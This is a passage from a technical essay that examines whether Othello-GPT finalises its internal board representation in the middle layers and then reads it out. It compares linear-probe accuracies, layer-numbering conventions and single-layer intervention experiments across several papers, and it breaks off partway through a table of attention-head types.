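# Do transformers complete their world model in the middle layers and then read it out?

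## What is claimed about the middle layers, and about which model?

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Its only input is the list of moves so far, and it is not given the board or the rules. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it to find out whether a network that learns only to continue sequences also forms a world model, which is an internal representation of the process behind those sequences. They found that a classifier could recover the state of the 64-square board from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on its way to a prediction.

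Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, then asked where Othello-GPT represents the board and how it uses that representation. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and its input passes through eight layers, or blocks, in sequence. They concluded that the board is "already finalized in the middle layers" and that the network recalls it from there to predict a move. They present this as a hypothesis when discussing their experiments, but as something demonstrated in their conclusion. They also allow that late in a game, when few continuations remain, the network may rely on "surface statistics", meaning correlations between moves, instead of the board.

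The claim has four parts, and each needs its own test:

1. The board is linearly readable. A simple linear classifier can recover the state of every square from the activations.
2. The board is complete by mid-depth. Past the middle blocks, its representation no longer improves.
3. Later blocks use it. They compute the legal moves from this representation and not by some other route.
4. Changes after that point do nothing. If someone alters the represented board in the late blocks, the predicted moves stay the same.

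Some of these claims can be true without the others. Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-block version in which the board was readable but, on their test, played no part in choosing the move. The other claims also don't imply that late changes to the board representation have no effect. If the last blocks still used the board, a late change would alter the move.

### The game

In Othello, two players place discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with four discs on the central squares, and black moves first. (An appendix by Hazineh and colleagues has white starting, but Li and colleagues, whose games all these papers use, have black.) *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divides the rules of play into three. First, a disc must go on an empty square. Second, it must flank the opponent, meaning that a straight line of opposing discs,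 horizontal, vertical or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another disc of the same player. Third, the players take turns, but a player who cannot flank anything has to pass. After a move, every flanked disc flips to the mover's colour.

In the opening position, black holds D4 and E5 and white holds D5 and E4, where the letter gives the row and the number gives the column. Black can start at C5, D6, E3 or F4. If black plays C5, the white disc on D5 lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it flips. White then has one disc left, on E4, and three legal replies: C4, which flanks D4; E6, which flanks E5; and C6, which flanks D5 along the diagonal. If D5 had stayed white, C6 would be illegal and B5, D3 and F5 would be legal, so the colour of that one disc determines whether white can play on four different squares. But the network's input at this point is the single token C5, and D5 does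 not appear in it.

The move also changes which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. D4 stays black, but it goes from being the current player's disc to being the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues label each square from the perspective of the player about to move, as mine, yours or empty, and so do Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. Linear classifiers do far better with these labels than with black, white and empty.

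### The network

Li and colleagues used a small GPT with 8 blocks, 8 attention heads per block and 512-dimensional activation vectors, about 25 million parameters in total. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, which excludes the central four. (The released code has a 61st token for passing, as Nanda notes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*.) The network was trained on 20 million synthetic games in which every move was legal but otherwise random. Knowing strategy therefore wouldn't help the network predict moves. The best possible prediction spreads probability evenly over the legal squares, which depend only on the current board and whose turn it is.

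The trained network's top prediction is illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy on championship games, which did worse, at 5.17%, but the claim about the middle layers concerns the version trained on random play. Memorised games cannot explain the low error, because when they removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, and trained again, the error on a test set that included such games was still only 0.02%. Cao and colleagues used a stricter measure, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, and found that it grows as the game goes on, to 7.1% at move 58.

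"Othello-GPT" now refers to a design more than to one network. Nanda and colleagues analysed the weights that Li and colleagues released. Hazineh and colleagues trained an eight-block network of the same design and several smaller ones, the smallest with one block and one head. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained theirs from scratch on 18 million games. A result that these groups agree on is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

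A transformer processes all positions of a sequence in parallel. In Othello-GPT, each position is one move. At each position, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a list of 512 learned numbers. Each block adds to this vector twice, first through attention and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Attention moves information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of what it extracts from the streams there, and adds a linear transformation of the result to the current stream. Heads can't use later positions, because the network could then copy the answer. The MLP processes each position separately. It passes the stream through 2,048 neurons, which become active for particular combinations of inputs, and adds the result back to the stream.

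Let $x_t^{(n)}$ be the residual stream at position $t$ after block $n$, with $x_t^{(0)}$ the embedding. Leaving out a rescaling step (layer normalisation), block $n$ computes

$$m_t^{(n)} = x_t^{(n-1)} + \sum_{h=1}^{8} \mathrm{Att}_{n,h}\left(x_{\le t}^{(n-1)}\right)$$

$$x_t^{(n)} = m_t^{(n)} + \mathrm{MLP}_n\left(m_t^{(n)}\right)$$

After block 8, a final linear map called the unembedding turns $x_t^{(8)}$ into one raw score, or logit, for each possible next move. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

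Each block adds to the stream and never replaces it, so the final vector is the embedding plus the output of every attention head and every MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel and its dimensions to memory, where what one block adds stays for all later blocks unless one of them cancels it. A board that is complete after block 5 could therefore remain available in block 8 without any block recomputing it.

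### Probes and edits

Researchers use a linear probe to test whether the board is readable. They freeze the network, collect residual streams from many games, and train a separate classifier on them. For each square, the classifier computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$, where $x$ is the residual stream vector and $W$ is a matrix that yields three scores, for mine, yours and empty. With one probe per block, they can measure how readable the board becomes with depth.

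The probe is deliberately weak because, as Nanda points out, a powerful enough classifier could extract the list of moves and work out the board itself, which would reveal nothing about the network. But even a perfect linear probe wouldn't show whether the network uses this information, since the board might be a by-product of some other computation.

Edits, also called interventions, address that gap. The experimenter pauses the computation at some depth, changes the residual stream so that the probe decodes a different board, lets the remaining blocks run, and checks whether the predicted moves fit the altered board. In the opening above, an edit that turns D5 from black back to white should lower the logit of C6 and raise those of B5, D3 and F5. Hazineh and colleagues edited one block at a time. The edits had an effect mostly in the middle blocks and none in the last two, which is the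 source of the idea that late changes are inert.

### Why the network cannot play the game through

An Othello program would normally store one board and update it after each move by placing the disc and flipping the discs it flanks. By move 40 the program has made 40 updates, each depending on the one before. Othello-GPT has eight blocks, so it has only eight steps that can build on one another.

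The update equations limit how far the network can carry a board forward move by move. Attention in block $n$ takes its input from streams that have come through block $n-1$. If the board at position 20 is complete after block 5, position 21 can first use it in block 6. Even if one block were enough to apply a move, the board would be complete after block 6 at position 21, after block 7 at position 22, and after block 8, the last block, at position 23. Nanda and colleagues likewise conclude that updating the board move by move would take as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60.

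If the board is complete by the middle blocks at every position, the network must compute up to 59 boards in parallel, each from the moves and from partial results at earlier positions. This is difficult because whether move 21 flips a given disc depends on that disc's colour, which depends on earlier flips, which depend on flips before those. One could therefore reasonably have expected the board to keep improving up to the last block.

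### What counts as a world model

Because people use the term loosely, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, proposed a definition that experiments can check. Let $W$ be the world, here a game in progress, and let $\alpha$ be the observation that turns it into input, here the transcript of moves. Cut the network at some depth. The lower part, $f_1$, turns the input into activations $Z$, and the upper part, $f_2$, turns $Z$ into the output $Y$. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two functions, $\varphi_1$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the activations to $M$, such that

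$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

For Othello-GPT, $M$ is the board, $\varphi_1$ maps the game to the state of each square, and $g$ is the linear probe. The equation requires $\varphi_1$ applied to the game and $g$ applied to the model's activations to give the same board, to a good approximation. Both functions must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. Without that restriction, almost any activations would satisfy the definition, because a sufficiently complicated $g$ can extract almost anything from them.

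Three further conditions keep out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function obtains it straight from the input. Brodjian and colleagues trained a network on a variant of Othello that keeps the normal placement rule but has no flipping, so each square always ends up with the same colour. A linear probe reads the board perfectly from this network, but also from the raw moves and from a network with random weights, so its success does not show that the network learned the board. In the standard game, a linear probe on the raw moves removes 79% of the error of a trivial guess, against 97.5% for a probe on the trained network. The claim that this network learned the board therefore rests on the gap between the two probes, which is mostly due to flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) isolates that gap in the network released by Li and colleagues by taking as its floor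 whatever one can predict about the board without computing flips. The linear probe for mine, yours and empty covers 92% of the distance from that floor to a perfect score, while the linear probe for black, white and empty does not reach the floor.

The model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output either. Othello-GPT's task is to score next moves, and two boards that differ in the colour of a disc can allow exactly the same moves, so the task does not hand over the board. (The word has nothing to do here with abilities that appear suddenly during training.)

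Finally, it is *causal* if some aspect $A$ of the output depends on it. Formally, there are functions $h$ from the output to $A$ and $\varphi_2$ from $M$ to $A$ with

$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

and $A$ must actually vary. For Othello, $A$ can be the set of squares that the network rates as playable, and $\varphi_2$ the rule that determines legal moves from a board. Edits are the natural test, because they change $M$ and check whether $A$ follows.

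The definition thus has counterparts for readability and use, but it doesn't require the world model to be complete by mid-depth or late changes to have no effect, since the cut can go anywhere. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a different picture, in which the residual stream serves as scratch paper where several layers gradually build up the world model while several layers already use it. Such a network would contain a learned, emergent and causal world model, but the account by Hazineh and colleagues would still be wrong about it. Li and colleagues also warn that a complete cut through a transformer includes the streams at all positions, because later attention can still fetch information from earlier moves. An edit at the last position alone leaves that information unchanged.

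### Two meanings of "recall"

When Hazineh and colleagues write that the transformer recalls the board, they mean that late blocks use a representation of the board that earlier blocks computed in the same forward pass and left in the residual stream. This representation is specific to the current game and is not stored in the weights.

In work on language models, recall often means retrieving a fact that training stored in the weights. In a very small example from Elhage and colleagues, a model can continue "Barack" with "Obama" even if the surname has not occurred in the text, because its embedding and unembedding matrices store the association. Othello-GPT's weights must likewise store whatever it uses in place of the rules, but they cannot store precomputed boards for all possible games because the game tree is far too large. Evidence that a language model retrieves facts in its middle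 layers therefore concerns a different process from the one claimed for Othello-GPT, and supports that claim only by analogy.

### Where the middle is

Other groups have described the same order of events with different layer numbers. In a post that came before the paper by Hazineh and colleagues, Nanda described the board as fully computed by layer 4 and then used by layers 5 and 6. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) assigns layers 0 to 4 to the board and layers 5 and 6 to the legal moves. Brodjian and colleagues find that the network appears to compress the history into a board at points 4 and 5, and that edits at a single point fail from point 6 onward. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different ways of numbering the layers. The labels translate as follows, where block $n$ is the $n$th block counted from 1, so block 8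 feeds the unembedding.

| Work | Labels it uses | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Hazineh and colleagues | layers 1–8 | layer 5 is block 5 |
| Li and colleagues | $x^1$–$x^8$ | $x^5$ is the stream after block 5 |
| Nanda and colleagues | $x^0$–$x^7$ (probe results) | $x^4$ is the stream after block 5 |
| Nanda | layers 0–7 | layer 4 is block 5 |
| Singh and colleagues | layers 0–7 | layer 4 is block 5 |
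| Cao and colleagues | layers 0–7 | layer 5 is block 6 |
| Brodjian and colleagues | points 0–8 | point 5 is the stream after block 5 |

Two entries are not fully certain. Nanda and colleagues use $x^0$ for the embedding in their equations, but the accuracies they list under $x^0$ to $x^7$ are almost certainly for blocks 1 to 8, because they match those of Hazineh and colleagues for layers 1 to 8 to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Li and colleagues give block 4 as the best block at which to start their edits in the main text, but block 5 in the appendices.

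When the papers' block numbering is aligned, Nanda reports that the model's representation of the board is complete after block 5, as do Singh and colleagues. Hazineh and colleagues report in their appendix that it is largely final from block 5 onward, and Brodjian and colleagues place its completion at blocks 4 and 5. These findings don't require a sharp boundary. In one of Nanda's first trials, an edit worked after block 4 but not really after block 5, which Nanda took as a sign that the processing spreads across neighbouring blocks.

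## At which layer can the board be read from the model?

Li and colleagues trained their first probes to label every square as black, white or empty. The lowest error for a linear probe was 20.4%, after block 3, and by block 8 the error had risen to 23.1%. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe had an error of 27% to 29%, so training the network seemed to have made the board only slightly easier to read. The error of a probe with one hidden layer fell from 11.3% after block 1 to 1.7% after block 7, while on the random network it stayed above 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

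Nanda doubted this. A probe with a hidden layer can do computation of its own, so it might be deriving black and white from simpler properties that the network stores linearly.

### Why black and white defeat a linear probe

The clue came from single neurons that were active on every other move. One neuron in block 6 was active on black's turns when D2 was white and E3 was black, and on white's turns when the colours were reversed. In both cases the opponent held D2 and the player about to move held E3 (D1 and E2 in Nanda's notation, which counts columns from 0). Nanda then trained one probe only on black's turns and another only on white's turns. Each probe was almost perfect on the turns it was trained for, and worked fairly well on the other player's turns once Nanda swapped its answers for black and white. The two probes had learned nearly opposite directions for colour.

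A little algebra shows why a single linear probe cannot cover both players. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be $+1$ on black's turns and $-1$ on white's. The disc is black when $m$ and $s$ have the same sign. If the residual stream stores both numbers linearly, a linear probe can compute a score $am + cs + k$ and answer "black" when the score is positive. To be right every time, it needs

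$$a + c + k > 0, \quad -a - c + k > 0, \quad a - c + k < 0, \quad -a + c + k < 0$$

The first two conditions add up to $k > 0$ and the last two to $k < 0$, so no choice of weights works. A probe with a hidden layer can separate the colors using ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum $\mathrm{ReLU}(m+s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-s)$ equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda suspects that the two-layer probe learned something like this.

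Whether a square is empty does not depend on whose turn it is, so a linear probe can still tell which squares are empty. Averaged over a game, about 47% of squares are. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right 73.5% of the time, which is close to the roughly 75% that later papers report for linear probes with black, white and empty as labels.

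When the labels are mine, yours and empty, the sign no longer flips and one linear probe works for all moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) gives the usual short rule that the current player owns the black discs on odd moves and the white discs on even moves. This rule fails after a pass, which changes the order of turns and leaves no mark in the input. *How High Is 0.6?* tested the released network and found it somewhat less reliable after a pass too, with a legal prediction in 99.94% of all positions but in only 98.67% of those that follow a pass.

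### Accuracy block by block

Hazineh and colleagues tried both sets of labels at every block of their own network, and Nanda and colleagues did the same for the released network. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe labels correctly, with the two-layer probe for comparison.

| After block | Two-layer, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Linear, black/white/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) | Linear, mine/yours/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) | Linear, mine/yours/empty (Nanda and colleagues) |
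|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7 | 75.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 92.5 | 75.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 95.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 96.6 | 75.7 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 75.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 98.2 | 75.4 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 98.3 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The last column needs care because Nanda and colleagues print all their results under the headings $x^0$ to $x^7$, but the rows do not seem to start at the same depth. Their two-layer row begins with 63.4% and 88.6%. The second figure matches what Li and colleagues found after block 1, so the first must belong to the embedding. The mine/yours row begins with 90.9%, which cannot come from the embedding because the embedding holds little more than the latest move. In a separate test, Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones from the embedding at most 76.8% of the time. The mine/yours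 row must therefore start after block 1. Comparing the rows as printed gives the mine/yours labels a lead of 27 percentage points in the first column, but their lead after block 1 is about two points.

Most of the improvement with depth is in identifying the colour of discs. Right after block 1's attention step, the probe already distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. If nearly all remaining errors concern discs, the probe gets roughly one disc in six wrong after block 1 and one in a hundred after block 6.

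The linear probe stops improving after block 6. Cao and colleagues take their own readings from the released network at this depth because accuracy is high there. The two-layer probe's accuracy drops from 98.3% to 95.4% in block 8, but this need not mean that the board becomes harder to read. To name a colour, that probe also needs information about whose turn it is, and this information may be what becomes harder to read just before the output.

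The rise with depth also occurs under non-standard rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on variants of Othello, some of them on several variants at once. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked for every variant, though less well in early layers and in the mixed networks. The moves in the training data matter more than the rules. In the network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games, even the two-layer probe's lowest error was 9.4%, reached after block 4.

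There are also signs that the blocks share one representation. A probe that Nanda trained after block 7 also worked after block 5 without retraining, though less well after blocks 4 and 8. Nanda and colleagues also found that probes trained at different depths point in similar directions. To check for a second copy, Singh and colleagues trained a probe after block 6, which reached 99.4% accuracy, and then removed the part of the stream that lies along its directions. (Each square has two such directions, because only the differences between the three scores matter.) A new probe trained on what was left scored 33%, which is the chance level for three equally common states. On ordinary positions, however, a probe could score about 47% by always answering "empty", so the figure is hard to compare with the others. If the result holds, the stream after block 6 contains no second linear copy of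 the board.

### How much of the accuracy depends on flips

Whether an accuracy of 90.9% after block 1 means that the model has nearly finished computing the board depends on how accurate one could be without computing any flips. Random networks are a poor guide to this. Li and colleagues report that linear probes on them are right 71% to 73% of the time, but Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37%, which is worse than always answering "empty".

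*How High Is 0.6?* replaces the random network with floors that use the moves alone. The author, Pranjal Garg, gave standard classifiers three increasingly detailed summaries of each game and asked them for the state of a square:

- The move number and the location of the square are enough for 62% accuracy.
- Adding whether one of the last four moves was on that square, and how far it is from the latest move, raises this to 66%.
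- Adding who placed the disc on the square, and how long ago, raises it to 80% for black, white and empty and to 81% for mine, yours and empty.

The third summary amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, so it is the floor that isolates flips. A probe's share of the distance from there to a perfect score is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

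The linear probe for mine, yours and empty again does best at block 6, where its accuracy of 98.6% gives the 92% from the previous section. With black, white and empty as labels, the two-layer probe reaches 89% and covers 45% of the distance, while the linear probe stays below the floor at 74.5%. These are low estimates, since Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square and earlier work used millions of games. Garg also gave one linear probe both the third summary and the residual stream. Adding the stream raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for mine and yours but did not change it for black and white.

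With the same floor and the accuracies that Nanda and colleagues report for the same network, $U$ is about 52% after block 1, 73% after block 2, 91% after block 4 and 97% after block 6. These numbers are rough because the two papers sampled positions differently, and a floor based on simple rules for guessing flips would be higher and would lower all of them. Even so, about half of what flips contribute still seems to be missing after block 1.

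### When is the board complete?

At the top end, small differences in accuracy matter more than they seem to, because a board has 64 squares. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with accuracy $p$ per square would get the whole board right with probability $p^{64}$. For the network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, this gives:

| After block | Accuracy per square | Wrong squares per board | Whole board right |
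|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 5.9 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 3.3 | 3% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 1.9 | 15% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 0.6 | 56% |
| 6–8 | 99.5% | 0.3 | 73% |

The layer at which the board is complete therefore depends on the threshold. If 98% of squares correct is enough, the board is complete after block 4. If the threshold is 99%, or a whole board that is right more often than not, it is complete after block 5. If "complete" means that the representation no longer improves, as the claim about the middle layers requires, it is complete after block 6, which removes almost half of the errors left after block 5. Block 6 of 8 is three quarters of the way through the network, so it is a stretch to call it a middle layer.

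Errors are only approximately independent, since wrong squares in Othello tend to occur together. One move can flip a line of discs, so a network that misses the move's effect will have several squares wrong at once. Errors are also more common in certain positions. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy drops towards the end of the game, and Li and colleagues found that smaller two-layer probes do worst on squares that have just changed or have stayed the same for a very long time. For a given accuracy per square, this clustering means fewer boards contain any error. If wrong squares always came in pairs, for example, the whole board would be right about 75% of the time after block 5 and 85% after block 6. The percentages in the last column are therefore probably too low, but block 6 would still improve on block 5.

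The network almost never makes an illegal move its first choice, even though the board read from it is wrong in perhaps a quarter of positions. A wrong disc often has no effect on which moves are legal, and the top prediction only has to be one of the legal squares. The error may also come from the probe, since a linear classifier trained on a finite sample can misread a square that the network represents correctly.

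### Other networks

The evidence from other architectures is of limited use for comparing layers. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of synthetic games, each model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. To test whether the models had learned the same thing, Yuan and Søgaard fitted a linear map between the final-layer activations of two models and measured how similar the results were, rather than probing individual squares. On synthetic games, with matched pairs of positions to fit the map, the cosine similarity was between 74% and 93%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the probes provide.

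That seems too strong. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage between 24% and 38% of their top predictions on synthetic games were illegal. Two models could also have similar activations because both track which squares are occupied, even if neither computes flips. Yuan and Søgaard compared layers for one pair, GPT-2 and Flan-T5, which have 12 decoder layers each, and found the greatest similarity around layer 11. However, the layer where the two models are most similar may not be where either completes a board.

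Chess is a closer parallel. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks, one with 8 layers and one with 16, on 16 million human games written as text. The probes classified each square into one of 13 states, since a square can be empty or hold any of six types of piece in either colour. Following Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen trained separate probes for white's moves and black's moves. The best accuracy was 99.1% in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger one, against about 75% for networks with random weights.

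The two chess networks completed the board at about the same fraction of their depth, not after a fixed number of layers. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the smaller network, much like Othello-GPT, while the larger one did not reach a similar accuracy until layer 12. (Karvonen's numbering is inconsistent about whether it starts at 0 or 1, so these may be blocks 7 and 13.) The larger network spread the work over twice as many layers, rather than completing the board just as early and using the extra layers to choose a better move, and its board was slightly more accurate.

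In the smaller Othello networks that Hazineh and colleagues trained, however, which have one or four blocks, the probe is about as accurate at any given layer as it is at the same layer of the eight-block network. A four-block network should therefore reach only about 98% accuracy per square, because it lacks the two further blocks that the eight-block network needs to reach its plateau. None of these papers reports per-square accuracy at each layer for an Othello network with more than eight blocks, so it is unclear whether accuracy in a deeper one would plateau at block 6 or later, as in chess.

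Different features become readable at different depths. Karvonen also trained probes to tell strong players from weak ones, and they were most accurate at the final layer. Karvonen guesses that the network estimates skill alongside the board and uses the estimate at the end to predict the move a player of that skill would make.

### Readable and used

The flat curve from block 6 to block 8 doesn't show how much the last blocks rely on the board, because the board stays in the residual stream whether or not they use it. The rising part of the curve is also hard to interpret. After block 4 the probe gets 98.3% of squares right, and block 5 could start working out legal moves from that unfinished board while it corrects the rest.

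Nanda adds that a probe can find the right information at the wrong layer if it picks up later features that the network computed from the property. Nanda's own probe could have had this problem, since it was trained on activations from after block 7, two blocks after the point where Nanda thinks the board is complete. But editing activations along the probe's directions after block 5 changed the predicted moves, so the probe had still found the right directions.

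In the network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, the board is as readable after blocks 7 and 8 as anywhere else, although their edits had no effect there.

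## What happens when the board is edited at a single layer?

The team that introduced Othello-GPT changed the board by replacing activations in every block from a chosen one to the last. Such an edit shows that the network uses the board, but not at which depth. Hazineh and colleagues edited one block at a time so that they could compare blocks. A longer, undated report by the same three researchers, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang, in *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, describes the method in more detail. They suspected that the original team had needed to edit many blocks only because it described the board as black and white, which the network does not represent linearly. (Even in the original experiment, editing one layer had some effect, as Li and colleagues point out in their later work on defining world models.)

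### How the edit works

The edit changes the residual stream only at the last position, where the network predicts the next move:

1. Run the network on a game and stop after block $n$. Let $z$ be the stream at the last move.
2. Apply the probe for that block, which gives $s = Wz + b$, three scores for each of the 64 squares.
3. Change $s$ to $s'$, the scores for the board that the network should have in place of the real one.
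4. Find a vector $z'$ that the probe decodes as $s'$.
5. Replace $z$ with $z'$, run the remaining blocks and record the logits.

Step 4 requires running the probe backwards. The researchers do this by gradient descent, adjusting a trial vector $z^*$ little by little until its scores are close to the desired ones:

$$z' = \arg\min_{z^*} \mathcal{L}(Wz^* + b,\; s')$$

This problem has many solutions. The probe turns 512 numbers into 192, so $z'$ can vary in at least 320 dimensions without changing the decoded board. Those dimensions may hold other information that the network uses, such as moves it has already computed. Plain gradient descent starting from $z$ changes only the directions that the probe reads, whereas starting from a random vector would leave noise in the rest. The researchers don't state where they started, but it was probably $z$, because their edits in the last blocks hardly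 changed the logits, and noise in most of the stream would have corrupted the logits.

### Flipping one disc at a time

Their first test was a latent saliency map, which shows how much each disc matters for one move. They flipped each disc in a separate run, with an edit after block 6, and recorded how the logit of the chosen move changed.

For example, after black opens with C5, white can legally reply at C6 because of the discs on D5 and E4. A map for C6 should show a drop when the edit flips either of those discs and little change when it flips any other. B5 is illegal in the same position but would be legal if either D5 or E5 were white, so a map for B5 should show a rise at those two squares.

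In the maps that Hazineh and colleagues published, flips that would make an illegal move legal raise its logit, and flips that would make a legal move illegal lower it. Damage to the network could explain some of the drops, but it would be unlikely to raise the logits of the specific moves that a flip would make legal. The evidence is qualitative, since the researchers judged a handful of maps by eye. They also noticed that the maps looked better at some blocks than at others, even among blocks 5 to 8, where the probes are about equally accurate.

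### Swapping one move for another

To compare blocks numerically, the experiment used pairs of boards, A and B, reached by playing two different legal moves from the same point in a game. The network ran on the game that ends in B, with one block edited so that the probe decoded A, and the resulting logits were compared with those from a normal run on A. The two boards can differ on many squares, so this is a harder test than flipping one disc.

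Suppose black opens with C5 in game A and E3 in game B. White's legal replies are C4, C6 and E6 in game A, and D3, F3 and F5 in game B. The boards differ on four squares, and a perfect edit from game B's board to game A's would move all the probability from game B's replies to game A's. If black opens game B with D6 instead, white has the same three replies as after C5, so even a perfect edit would not change which replies are legal.

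The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the logits from the normal runs, and $\ell_{B \to A}^{(n)}$ the logits after an edit at block $n$. The effect of the edit is the gain in similarity:

$$\Delta_n = \cos\left(\ell_A,\, \ell_{B \to A}^{(n)}\right) - \cos\left(\ell_A,\, \ell_B\right)$$

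Hazineh and colleagues computed the gain for every block and for games of different lengths, averaged over 50 games. It was largest in the middle blocks and early in the game. In the last two blocks, they found no effect on the move. Chiu and colleagues describe "very little" change in the logits there. The result surprised Hazineh and colleagues because the probe is near its highest accuracy in these blocks.

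The difference between the middle and the end is probably real, since editing the last layer also made the saliency maps worse. The sizes of the gains are much less reliable, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the cosine similarity but not the predicted probabilities. In games that Nanda examined, legal moves had log probabilities of about −2 and illegal ones about −11. If these values are used as logits and each board has eight legal moves out of 60, the predictions for two boards with no legal move in common still have a similarity of 0.90, so a perfect edit could gain only 0.10. Adding 11 to every logit reduces the similarity to 0, and a perfect edit then gains 1.

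The maximum gain also depends on the position. With two legal moves on each board instead of eight, the similarity before the edit rises to 0.98, so a perfect edit gains a quarter as much. Dividing each gain by the maximum gain, $1 - \cos(\ell_A, \ell_B)$, would correct for this. Hazineh and colleagues plot the similarity with and without the edit, but they judge the effect by the difference.

Hazineh and colleagues suggest that edits have less effect late in the game because the network may switch to surface statistics. In their longer report, they suspect instead that the trend comes from comparing logits from positions with many legal moves to logits from positions with few. The second explanation seems more likely, but it can't fully explain the trend because there are few legal moves in the opening too. When Nanda and colleagues edited positions after move 30, at several blocks rather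 than a single layer, the average number of wrong moves fell from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network still uses the board late in the game.

Hazineh and colleagues also report no control in which they push the stream equally far in a random direction. This is a minor gap for the middle blocks, since a random push would rarely make the logits resemble those of one particular other board. It is more serious for the late blocks, because if a random push of the same size also had no effect there, the edit might have been too small.

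*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) includes controls of this kind for a 28-layer language model that chooses moves in a board game. The researchers took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the activations at the answer position from one board's run into the other's. At layer 25, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the copy and 12 with a copy from an unrelated board. The same copy at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Copying the whole activation can transfer a finished decision as well as the board state, so the success at layer 25 doesn't conflict with the late-layer failures in Othello-GPT. Hazineh and colleagues could have used such a copy as a ceiling for their board edits, because they already had the activations for board A. Comparing the full copy with a board edit at each block would have shown how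 much of the difference between the two runs lies in the probe's directions.

### Smaller networks

Hazineh and colleagues repeated the experiment on networks with fewer blocks and heads. The smallest, with one block and one head, makes a legal move about 95% of the time. A probe can read the board in one-block networks, but edits had no effect on these networks. Chiu and colleagues take this as a sign that a network can play by memorisation, without using its representation of the board.

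The paper also mentions a simpler explanation. In a one-block network, the probe can only go after the last block, where only the unembedding remains. The unembedding is linear, so it can add up the contributions of separate squares but can't check the combination of squares that makes a move legal. The edit would therefore fail even if the block's MLP had already used the board. An edit between the attention step and the MLP would be a fairer test. The same reasoning applies to edits after block 8 of the full network, so the failure at block 7 is more informative than the one at block 8.

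A network with four blocks and a single head behaved much like the full eight-block network. Edits worked best about halfway through and did very little in the last two blocks. This counts against the idea that late edits fail because the board is already final. The board in the four-block network should still be improving between blocks 3 and 4, as it does in the full network, yet edits at these blocks hardly matter. In the full network, edits work best at around block 4. The failed edits in the two networks were a similar distance from the output, even though the board was not equally complete.

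### The census of attention heads

The inference that the board is final from about block 5 also rests on where the attention heads look. Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of the eight-block network into four types:

- "Mine" heads attend to earlier moves by the player about to move.
- "Theirs" heads attend to moves by the player who has just moved.
- First-token heads attend only to the first move of the game.
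- Last-token heads attend only to the latest move or the one before it.

They report each type's share of the heads in a block as a percentage. Each block has eight heads, so one head is 12.5%, and the table below shows the shares as numbers of heads.

| Block | Mine | Theirs | First-token | Last-token | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
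| 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
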